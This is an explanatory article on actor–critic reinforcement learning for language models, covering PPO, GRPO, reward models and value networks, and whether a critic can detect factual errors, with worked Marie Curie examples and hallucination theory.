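# Actor–critic methods for language models and whether a critic can catch factual errors

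## The actor–critic method and what counts as a factual error

Actor–critic methods are algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward rather than by copying correct answers. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how much reward those actions are likely to bring. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. Researchers first used these methods for control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, and since the mid-2010s they have also used them to train language models. In that setting, the actor is the language model and the critic scores its writing.

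Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and a critic, which already scores their output, seems like a natural way to catch these errors. Whether it can depends on what it was trained to predict and what information it has. A low score is evidence of an error only after someone has compared such scores with the facts.

### Text generation as a series of decisions

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far, then draws one and appends it. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the actor, the text so far (including the user's question) is the state s, and the next token is the action a. The actor's probabilities over next tokens are its policy, π(a | s). The next state s′ is always s with a appended. *Trust the Critic More*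 (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses this formulation for training on mathematical proofs. The reward is zero for every token before the last, and the finished text receives a score R between 0 and 1.

A score that arrives only at the end leaves open which of several hundred tokens deserved it. This is where value comes in. V(s) is the reward that the actor would collect on average if it continued from s to the end many times over. It belongs to a text and an actor together, since the same half-finished sentence is worth more to an actor that usually completes it well. The advantage of a token is the amount by which writing it beats what the actor would have done on average from the same point. With no reward before the end, that is just the change in value:

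A(s, a) = V(s′) − V(s)

Training uses these quantities through the policy gradient. Write θ for the actor's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and J(θ) for its average reward. The direction in which to change θ is then

∇J(θ) ∝ E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · (Q(s, a) − b(s)) ]

E is an average over texts that the actor writes, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after writing a in state s, which here equals V(s′). The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more probable, and the bracket sets the size and sign of the step. The baseline b(s) can be any number that does not depend on the token. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all tokens sum to one, so a push common to all of them cancels out. It can make the gradient estimate much less noisy. The usual choice is V(s), which makes the bracket equal to the advantage.

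Nobody can compute V exactly for a real language model, so actor–critic training uses a learned estimate instead. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the general one-step error as r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the immediate reward and γ discounts later rewards. When γ = 1 and reward comes only at the end, the error is V(s′) − V(s) for every token except the last, and R − V(s) for the last. The one-step error equals the advantage if the estimates are right, but any mistakes in them directly affect the actor's training.

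### A worked example: Marie Curie's birth

Suppose an actor is writing a short biography that includes the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867." The actor gets a reward of 1 if a check against an encyclopedia finds no false statement in the finished text, and 0 otherwise. The value at any point is then the probability that the finished text will pass. The figures below are invented, and the year counts as a single token.

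After "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in" the value stands at 0.70, meaning that about 70 of 100 continuations by this actor would pass. The actor writes 1876. The value drops to 0.10, and the one-step error for that token is

0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60

The value does not reach zero because the actor may still retract the date or the check may miss it. Training makes 1876 less probable after those words.

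The correct year's advantage is much smaller in magnitude than a wrong year's. Suppose the actor writes 1867 with probability 0.80 and a wrong year otherwise, and the value is 0.70 before the year and 0.10 after any wrong year. The value after 1867 must then be 0.85 for the average to be 0.70, so the advantage is +0.15 for 1867 and −0.60 for a wrong year. Weighted by their probabilities, these advantages cancel (0.80 × 0.15 = 0.20 × 0.60), as advantages always do at a given point.

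The critic's value predicts reward, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the sentence is false. The value may also fall when the actor starts a sentence about Curie's schoolteachers, a subject it tends to get wrong, even though it has not yet written anything untrue. If the reward came from readers who never check dates, 1867 and 1876 would earn the same reward, and an accurate critic would show no drop.

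### How much weight the critic's estimate gets

Most training algorithms mix the critic's estimates with the reward the finished text received. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation, adds the one-step errors for the current token and all later ones, weighting the error k tokens ahead by λᵏ, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the current error, V(s′) − V(s), remains. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the estimate becomes R − V(s).

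The choice of λ matters for locating errors. Suppose the biography with the wrong year fails the check, so that R = 0, and the value was 0.68 before "Warsaw" and 0.70 after it. With λ = 1, the correct word "Warsaw" gets −0.68 and the wrong year gets −0.70. With λ = 0, they get +0.02 and −0.60. The λ = 1 estimate is still right on average over many texts, because "Warsaw" also appears in biographies that pass, but it gives almost no information about where the mistake is in a single text. The λ = 0 estimate does show where the mistake is, provided the critic is accurate.

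According to Wen and colleagues, existing methods for training language models against automatic checks keep λ very close to 1, and training on human feedback typically sets it to about 0.95. Researchers have generally considered learned critics too inaccurate to rely on without the final reward.

### From pole balancing to translation

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) described a system of two simple adaptive units that learned to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing the cart. One unit chose the pushes, and the other, an "adaptive critic", gave it predictions to learn from. Sutton's learning rule for the critic grew into temporal-difference learning, which trains each prediction on the next one instead of waiting for the final outcome.

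Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) later analyzed a class of these algorithms mathematically. The critic learns by temporal differences, on a faster time-scale than the actor so that it can keep up with the actor's changing policy. The actor uses the critic's information to move in an approximate gradient direction. They also showed that the critic's features, the quantities from which it computes its estimate, should span a subspace determined by the actor's parameterization. A critic can therefore serve its purpose by representing only the parts of its environment that bear on the actor's next adjustment.

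Actor–critic methods moved to text with machine translation. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a German–English translator alongside a critic that estimated, for each candidate next token, the score the finished translation would get. The score was BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. They gave the critic that reference as an input because the score depends on it, and they dropped the critic after training. The critic therefore never had to assess a translation without a reference.

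Bahdanau and colleagues took several precautions to make this work. They first trained the actor on ordinary examples, then trained the critic on the frozen actor's output, because a random actor and a random critic can't give each other a useful training signal. They also held down the critic's estimates for rarely sampled tokens, which it could otherwise overestimate severely. A slowly updated copy of the critic supplied its training targets. When they removed this copy, the critic's squared error fell but its values became very unreliable as a training signal, so evidently a critic can fit its own targets well and still guide training poorly.

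Other early critics learned targets that had even less to do with accuracy. In *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a critic to predict the expected reward of a partial sentence. The target was 1 for sentences from real text and lower for sentences the actor generated. Such a critic learns what real news prose looks like, so it would have little basis for giving a false sentence a low score if the sentence was written in good journalistic style.

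### PPO and learning from human feedback

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, became the common actor–critic algorithm for language models, although Schulman and colleagues tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In the language-model version, each round starts with the actor writing a batch of texts. A reward model or a check scores them, and a value network estimates the value at each token. The algorithm combines the two into advantages and then makes several passes over the batch, adjusting the actor each time. For each token it tracks the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the new policy and under the policy that wrote the text, and it maximizes the average of

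min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. In the Curie example the advantage is negative, so if the actor had given 1876 a probability of 0.05, the incentive to lower it ends at 0.04 until the next round starts from fresh texts.

Clipping made a large difference in the original tests. Schulman and colleagues used seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty. However, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, clipping limits the incentive for large changes without constraining the ratio itself, so large changes are still possible.

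The value network is trained at the same time, solely to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and a target computed from the rewards.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used PPO to train a language model with a reward learned from human labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the same method for summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used it on OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. People preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

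The reward in these systems has a second ingredient. In the summarization work it was the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from:

R = r − β · log( π(text) / π₀(text) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Implementations commonly apply the penalty at each token, so the reward before the final token is only approximately zero. The value network therefore learns to predict a combination of the reward model's score and closeness to the starting model. Its estimate can fall because the text has become unusual for the starting model, even if the text is no worse or less accurate.

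### GRPO, or doing without the value network

A value network is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, notes that it is typically about as large as the actor, and that a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train a network that is accurate at every token. The alternative it proposes, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, keeps PPO's clipped objective and drops the value network. The actor writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. For answer i with reward rᵢ, every token gets the same advantage:

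Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the actor writes four Curie biographies and one fails the check because it has the wrong year, 1876. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Every token in the failed biography gets −1.73, including the correct "Warsaw", and every token in the other three gets +0.58. If all four biographies had the same wrong year and failed, each reward would equal the mean and the actor would learn nothing from the group.

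DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers per question. Their model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer-grained variant, in which a second kind of reward model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from the steps that follow. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company also adopted GRPO for its large general model. GRPO saves memory because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, training still has to hold the current actor and the reference model in memory but no longer needs a value function.

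GRPO removes the critic, the only component that scored unfinished text and so might have helped catch false statements. The remaining reward is a single number for the whole answer.

Critics have since returned in several forms, most of which supply only a baseline. Wen and colleagues go further and set λ to 0 on problems where their critic has already been accurate. On those problems, the actor writes a passage of up to 10,000 tokens and learns from the critic's estimate at the end of it, without finishing the proof. On olympiad problems, this method passed GRPO's best average score of 18.5% using 2.5 times less computation to generate text, and it peaked at 20.57%. Like the translation critic of 2016, their critic is given a correct solution when one is available.

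### Four kinds of critic

The word "critic" now covers components that have little in common beyond evaluating an actor's output.

A reward model takes a finished text and returns one score. In the summarization work, labellers chose the better of two summaries, and training minimized −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred summary, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score therefore reflects the labellers' preferences, but only within limits. When the researchers trained a policy too hard to maximize the scores of an earlier version of their reward model, those scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences.

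A value network reads an unfinished text and predicts the reward still to come. It is easy to confuse with a reward model because the two are often built almost identically. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) starts its value model from the reward model's parameters, as the summarization researchers did. The two still have different jobs, as shown by the algorithm in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), which runs one value model alongside several reward models.

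A scoring head is a small layer that takes a language model's internal activations and returns a number. Researchers train it directly on statements labeled correct or incorrect, rather than relying on people's preferences to favor correct statements.

A text critic is a language model that reads a text and writes down what is wrong with it. A reader can look up the point it objects to, which isn't possible with only a score, such as 0.10.

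A critic's output alone does not show which kind of critic it is. Wen and colleagues' critic is a language model that answers a written prompt, but its answer is a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and it is trained to predict future reward. It therefore functions as a value network, though it is built differently.

Critics of each of these kinds also differ in the information they can use. A closed-book critic has only what its model retained from training, so to check "born in 1876" it has to recall Curie's birth year. A critic with sources can look up the year in documents it has been given or can search for.

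### False statements and unsupported ones

A factual error is a false statement about the world, while an unsupported claim is one that the supplied sources do not back. Researchers call both hallucinations, but a statement can be one without being the other. If an article about Curie leaves out her birth year and a summary adds "1867", the addition is true but unsupported. If the article misprints the year as 1876 and the summary copies it, the summary is faithful to its source but contains a factual error.

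Labels such as "accuracy" can obscure whether a system is being judged on truth or on faithfulness to a source. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people rated summaries for accuracy, defined as the degree to which the statements in a summary are stated in the post. A correct summary of a Reddit user's invented story would therefore receive the top accuracy rating. This is a sensible standard for summaries, but good results on it show that a system sticks to its source, not that it can distinguish true claims from false ones.

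In a small test from the same work, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries and compared the reward models' scores for the original and altered versions. The smaller reward model scored the original higher in 92.9% of cases and the larger one in 97.2%. Both models had access to the source post, so the test measured whether they could detect a departure from a source. They also had two versions to compare, so random guessing would be right half the time. A critic that ranks such a pair correctly may still fail to flag the faulty summary on its own, and catching errors usually involves judging one text at a time.

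### Sensitivity, false alarms and precision

For a critic that flags individual claims, sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors.

Take 1,000 claims of which 50 are false, and a critic with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It catches 40 of the 50 errors. It also flags 95 of the 950 true claims. Its precision is

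40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

so seven out of ten flags are mistaken, even though both of the critic's own rates look respectable. The cause is the scarcity of errors. Run the same critic on a test set in which half of the 1,000 claims are false, and it makes 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, for a precision of 89%. Test sets with many planted errors can therefore flatter a critic badly. And the better the actor gets, the worse the problem becomes: with only 10 false claims in 1,000, precision falls to about 7%. Fewer false alarms help more than extra sensitivity here. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% in the original example lifts precision to 81%, while perfect sensitivity would lift it only to 34%.

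Accuracy, the share of claims that the critic classifies correctly, is close to useless when only 5% of claims are false. A critic that never flags anything would score 95%, higher than the 89.5% scored by the critic in the example.

A critic that outputs a number, such as a scoring head or a value network, has no fixed sensitivity until someone chooses the score below which it flags a statement. A higher cutoff catches more errors but also flags more true statements, so the detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, and vice versa.

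All these counts require knowing which 50 claims are false. To find out, we need a validator, an outside check that decides whether an objection is right, for instance by comparing the claim with Wikipedia. A second language model working from memory is a weak validator because it may share the critic's mistakes. If both models give Curie's birth year as 1876, the critic's objection to the correct year, 1867, is counted as a caught error.

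## What theory says a critic can know about truth

A value network learns to predict reward, so it tracks truth only as far as the reward does. If raters cannot check Marie Curie's birth year, even a perfect critic's estimate does not drop when the actor writes 1876 instead of 1867, and training gives the actor no reason to avoid the error. More data or a larger network would not change this, because the critic already predicts the reward correctly.

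If the rater checks dates only occasionally, a wrong year lowers the value only slightly. Suppose the value after the correct year is 0.85, as before, and the rater looks up the date in one biography out of ten and gives 0 if it is wrong. The value after 1876 is then 0.85 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77. Errors in a learned estimate can easily hide a difference of less than 0.09. If the rater misremembers the year as 1876 and marks down 1867, an accurate critic gives the true sentence the lower value.

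Raters can also notice a false date without knowing the true one. If the actor gives Curie's birth year as 1876 and then writes that she died in 1934 at the age of 66, some raters will do the subtraction and see the contradiction. A critic that has learned how such biographies continue could lower its estimate as soon as 1876 appears. But it would be predicting a visible contradiction, so its estimate would not drop if the actor usually adjusted the age to match.

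### Why a reward for correct answers favours guessing

The reward best suited to catching errors is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The value of a text is then the probability that the answer will be correct, which is about as close as a value network can come to measuring truth. Even so, training with this critic can teach the actor to present guesses as facts.

Suppose the actor has a 25% chance of guessing a birth year correctly. The guess is worth 0.25, and "I don't know" is worth 0. If the actor currently does each half the time, the value before it chooses is 0.125, so guessing has an advantage of +0.125 and admitting ignorance has −0.125. Now let a wrong answer cost 1 point. The guess is worth

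0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5

and the advantages become −0.25 for guessing and +0.25 for "I don't know".

The critic was perfectly accurate in both cases. Under the first reward, its estimate of 0.25 means the answer is probably wrong, and a system that withheld every answer valued below 0.5 would withhold this one. Policy-gradient training instead compares the guess with the alternatives, so it favors a guess valued at 0.25 over an alternative valued at 0.

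Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove the general version: whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer, abstaining is never the best response under 0/1 grading. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and charge t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score of an answer that is correct with probability p is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

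which is above 0 exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9.

Their concern is mainly with benchmarks, since developers select models by benchmark scores. Nine of the ten popular ones they examined used 0/1 grading with no credit for "I don't know". The later, peer-reviewed version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment that shows how this can count against a critic. Each of four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. With GPT-5, the share of correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. The reported scores imply that the share of wrong answers fell much further, from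 44% to 14%. So the check removed about two thirds of the errors, and a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would still have marked GPT-5 down for using it. Accuracy fell for the other three models too. When the questions stated the penalty, the versions with the check scored higher for all four models at every penalty tested. (At zero penalty, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

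### The reduction from writing to classifying

Kalai and colleagues also connect an actor's error rate to a classification problem. Their result concerns base models, which are language models trained on a large body of text before any reinforcement learning, although the connection to classification makes it look like a theorem about critics.

They start with a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error. The training text is ideal and contains no errors. The classification problem, which they call "Is-It-Valid", draws half its cases from the training distribution and half uniformly at random from the errors, and asks which are valid. Any base model can serve as a classifier here: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/n_error, and an error otherwise. The inequality is

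err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − n_valid / n_error − δ

where

- err is the probability that a text generated by the base model is an error;
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid cases that the model's thresholded probability classifies wrongly;
- n_valid and n_error are the numbers of valid texts and of errors;
- δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts.

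The last term is a weak measure of calibration, and ordinary training tends to make it small. If the two totals differed, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the training loss, so the totals should be close in a well-trained model.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. The classifier's mistakes above the threshold are errors that it accepts. Each adds 1/(2 · n_error) to err_iiv, but the actor writes it with a probability of more than 1/n_error, so it adds at least twice as much to err. The mistakes below the threshold are valid texts that the classifier rejects. A calibrated actor puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/n_error, so together they take up at most n_valid/n_error of that total, and the rest falls on errors.

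An example with birthdays shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the training text never gave a certain person's birthday, and take the 365 statements that each give a different date for it. A model that has learned only that birthdays are dates assigns each statement a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. It misclassifies all the valid cases and none of the errors, so err_iiv is 0.5. No statement has a probability above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

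For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the paper derives a second bound. Apart from correction terms, a base model's error rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 version extends it to prompts and to "I don't know" answers. One correction term shrinks slowly. It is still about 0.12 with a million training examples, but it is negligible at the scale of modern training data.

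### What the inequality means for a separate critic

The classifier in the inequality compares the actor's own probability for a text with a threshold, and does not use a value network, a scoring head or a second model. The inequality therefore implies that a calibrated actor must write many errors if its own probabilities do a poor job of separating valid texts from errors. It does not limit how well another component could detect those errors.

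The converse also fails, because a model that is usually wrong can still yield an accurate classifier. Suppose the model gives 90% to one wrong date, 10% to the right one and nothing to the rest. It is wrong nine times out of ten. Thresholding its probabilities gives a classifier that accepts those two dates and correctly rejects the other 363, so err_iiv is 1/728, or about 0.14%, and δ is 0. The classifier fails only on the one error the actor makes, which a uniform draw from the 364 possible errors will rarely pick. For the same reason, any critic can look nearly perfect if researchers test it on randomly planted errors.

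A closed-book critic trained on the same text as the actor has no more information than the actor about a birthday that the text leaves out. It could still be useful, because it could detect that the actor is guessing without having the correct date. If it flags every birthday the actor gives for obscure people, 364 out of 365 flags will be correct. A value network trained on checked answers could learn to do this. Because it would be predicting that the actor lacks the information, it would give the one correct guess the same low value as the wrong ones.

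A system can also use a critic of this kind to replace flagged answers with "I don't know". Its output then no longer matches the training distribution, so δ becomes large and the bound no longer guarantees errors. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a simpler system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise responds "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The 2026 version adds that models that have been trained further should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

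Xu and colleagues have argued for a stronger kind of inevitability. According to *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), they showed that for some possible world, any language model would make infinitely many errors. The paper objects that this requires an infinite supply of questions, and it cites a reply by Suzuki and colleagues that such errors can be made statistically negligible in practice. Showing that errors are infinite in number doesn't give their rate, so a developer can't use the result to estimate whether a critic would catch half of the actor's mistakes or nearly all of them.

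### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about a detector separate from the actor. It defines a world as a set of true statements and assumes a possibly infinite list of candidate worlds, one of which is the real one. The detector receives true statements from the real world one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. At each step, the detector can make finitely many queries about whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate world or to the set of statements the actor can produce. It then outputs a verdict on whether everything in the actor's set is true. The detector succeeds if its verdicts are always right from some finite point on.

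These assumptions mostly favor the detector. The training statements contain no mistakes, and the detector has unlimited computing power and time. Karbasi and colleagues chose such conditions so that a negative result would reflect the difficulty of the task itself. They prove that even under these conditions, detection is possible only for lists of worlds where a learner could work out from true statements alone which world is real. Learning theorists have studied that problem since the 1960s, and Angluin showed in 1980 that few lists meet the necessary condition.

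The obstacle is that true statements never rule out a world in which more is true. Number all statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n only the first n statements are true, and in one further world all of them are. The actor may assert any statement. An adversary who controls the order can then defeat any detector:

1. It shows statement 1 over and over. If this went on forever, the real world would be world 1, where the actor makes errors, so a successful detector must at some point declare that there are errors.
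2. Once that happens, the adversary moves on to statement 2 and repeats it until the detector declares errors again, as it must in case the real world is world 2.
3. It continues in this way through all the statements.

Every statement has now appeared, so all of them are true and the actor never errs, yet the detector has flagged errors infinitely many times. A detector that stopped flagging errors would fail in one of the smaller worlds.

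The paper gives an example in which each possible world consists of the multiples of a whole number, and it states that no detector exists for that list of worlds. This seems to be a slip. If the real world is the even numbers, for instance, the number 2 eventually appears, and from then on the smallest number seen identifies the world. Detection is therefore possible by the paper's own theorem, whose proof doesn't depend on the example.

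Labelled errors remove the obstacle for every list of worlds, provided the detector eventually sees every statement, true and false, with a correct label. The detector can report no errors until it finds a statement labelled false that the actor can produce, and report an error from then on. If such a statement exists, the detector finds it after finitely many steps and is right from that point; if none exists, it is right throughout.

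The strategy amounts to a lookup table, so the positive theorem is weaker than it may sound. The detector never has to judge a statement it hasn't seen labelled, and until the relevant label arrives it wrongly classifies the actor as free of errors. The theorem also concerns a single verdict on everything the actor can produce, while a useful critic has to judge particular sentences. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, how much computation it takes and what happens if some labels are wrong.

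They present their results as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes their work as a boundary result, in which detection is impossible from correct examples alone but becomes possible once experts label counterexamples. How well the results support this method depends on the labels. In the theorem, a negative example is a false statement correctly labeled as false. When a rater who can't check Curie's birth year prefers one biography to another, that preference doesn't provide a correct label for the year. A reward based on an encyclopedia check comes much closer, but a score of 0 for the whole biography doesn't show which statement was false.

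### Is checking easier than writing?

Hope for critics rests largely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For some tasks this is clearly true. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A reader can verify each step of a proof without being able to invent it. In these cases the checker needs only the answer and some general rules. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" is different, because nothing in it shows whether the year is right. To check the year from memory, the critic has to know the same fact the actor needed to write it.

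In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model gains from checking its own answers. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model score each one, and discarded those with low scores. Their "generation–verification gap" is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all 128. If the model's scores carry no information about correctness, the gap is zero.

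The test of factual recall used 3,610 trivia-like questions with known answers from Natural Questions. Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered 13.87%, 29.09% and 41.45% correctly. Checking raised accuracy by at most 0.79 percentage points, and with a fixed cutoff it slightly lowered the accuracy of the two larger models. On school mathematics, by contrast, the medium-sized and large models all improved when they reasoned before giving a score.

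Checking that is easy in principle may still be too hard for a particular model. Song and colleagues gave the same model family 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, whose solutions anyone can check by looking for repeated numbers. Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.82% to about 26%, while the smaller models gained almost nothing. When they paired different models, larger checkers helped more, but larger generators made mistakes that were harder to detect. A critic may therefore become less useful as the actor improves.

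Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that checking an answer can be easier than producing it, even for pure recall. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. They then asked each model to produce the answer, to confirm the correct answer and to reject a wrong one. All eight learned to check answers before they learned to produce them. Partway through training, some checked answers with accuracy well above chance while producing almost no correct ones. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while the ability to check them faded more slowly and levelled off higher.

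The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Song and colleagues asked models to reject their own mistakes, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers. As an invented example, suppose a model has partly learned that Curie was born in 1867. Among 40 possible years, it gives 30% probability to 1865, 20% to 1867 and about 1.3% to each of the others. If asked for the year, it gives the most probable one, 1865, and is wrong. It would also choose 1865 over 1867 if offered both, but it would choose 1867 over a randomly picked wrong year 38 times out of 39. Weak knowledge is enough to reject most errors, but often not the one that the same model would make. An actor with different training may make different mistakes, so a separate critic could do better, unless the two models share the same misconceptions.

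Checking from memory still requires some exposure to the fact. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which have high, medium and low coverage on the web, respectively. With the least coverage, the models could neither produce nor check the answers. With more, they could check answers but not reliably produce them, and with the most, they could do both. The models did not fully reach that last stage for lottery numbers in any year. A closed-book critic would then be useful for facts that it has seen often enough to recognize but that the actor has not learned well enough to write.

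Facts that change over time cause a different problem. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models produced the new answer but still confirmed both. The new training text did not include a statement that the old answer was now false. Real news usually omits this too, since a report about a new prime minister need not include a correction of earlier statements about the old one. A critic that behaved like these models would accept an outdated claim even after learning the current answer.

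A critic that can look things up doesn't have to rely on memory, and it can take its search terms from the sentence under review. Its task is then much closer to checking a factorisation, provided that the source is correct and the critic reads it properly. But some answers can't be found, such as a birthday that no public document records. Kalai and colleagues point out that 0/1 grading still rewards an actor for guessing whenever a search doesn't produce a confident answer.

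## Measurements of value networks during training

The theory so far applies to a value network that predicts reward accurately. Real value networks learn from a limited number of texts, each with a single score at the end, and may predict reward badly. Researchers can measure the error because the true value at any point in a text is the average reward of the actor's continuations from that point, and they can sample as many continuations as their compute allows.

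### Sampling the true value

The test has five steps:

1. The actor answers a question, and the researchers cut the answer off at some point.
2. They feed the unfinished text back to the actor and have it write the rest many times, say 128.
3. They score every finished text and average the scores. With a reward of 1 or 0, the average is the share of continuations that succeed.
4. They run the critic on the same unfinished text and compare its estimate with that average.
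5. To find out whether the critic registers a particular passage, they repeat the procedure just after it and compare the two changes.

Returning to an earlier state is easy with text, because feeding the same words back to the actor restores that state exactly. Most other environments in reinforcement learning allow a restart only from the beginning.

The sampled value is an estimate. If the true value is p, the standard error from K continuations is √(p(1 − p)/K), which is at most 0.044 for 128 continuations and 0.031 for 256. This is precise enough to detect a large change, such as the one in the Curie example, where about 90 of 128 continuations would pass before the wrong year and about 13 after it, but a change of a few hundredths could be chance.

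If an actor usually corrects a certain kind of error, making that error barely lowers the expected reward, so a critic is right to leave its value estimate nearly unchanged. If the average reward of sampled continuations drops sharply after an error but the critic's estimate does not, the critic has missed an error that affects the outcome.

### Ranking reasoning steps

In *VinePPO*, first circulated in 2024, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) gave the first clear evidence that value networks for language models do poorly on this test. They used PPO to train DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH competition problems and sampled 256 continuations at each reasoning step. They counted the critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the sampled value. The share of correct estimates started low and rose to about 65%. Many of the errors were large, and the critic often rated hopeless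 partial solutions as promising or the reverse.

A critic with poor absolute estimates might still rank alternatives correctly. To test this, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest sampled value. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The critic's accuracy stayed near chance for most of training and improved only slightly. Some of these choices were between steps of nearly equal value, because many steps hardly change the chance of success. Even so, averaging the results of a few fresh continuations per step identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training, so the task was feasible.

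Explained variance, the usual check on a value network, would not have revealed the problem. It is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of the rewards, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. For example, suppose the actor solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that recognizes the type of problem and outputs 0.95 or 0.05 at every token has an explained variance of 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81, but it cannot locate mistakes because its estimate stays the same throughout a solution.

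The critic's errors also grew as the solution went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) reports the same pattern for an ordinary PPO critic. Its mean squared error reached about 0.15 at the last point measured, compared with at most 0.25 for a critic that always predicts 0.5.

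These errors limited the actor's accuracy. When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the value network with averages over nine sampled continuations per reasoning step and left the rest of PPO unchanged, the actor became more accurate on both MATH and GSM8K. The extra sampling made each training step up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the actor still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time.

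### A false claim that raised the critic's estimate

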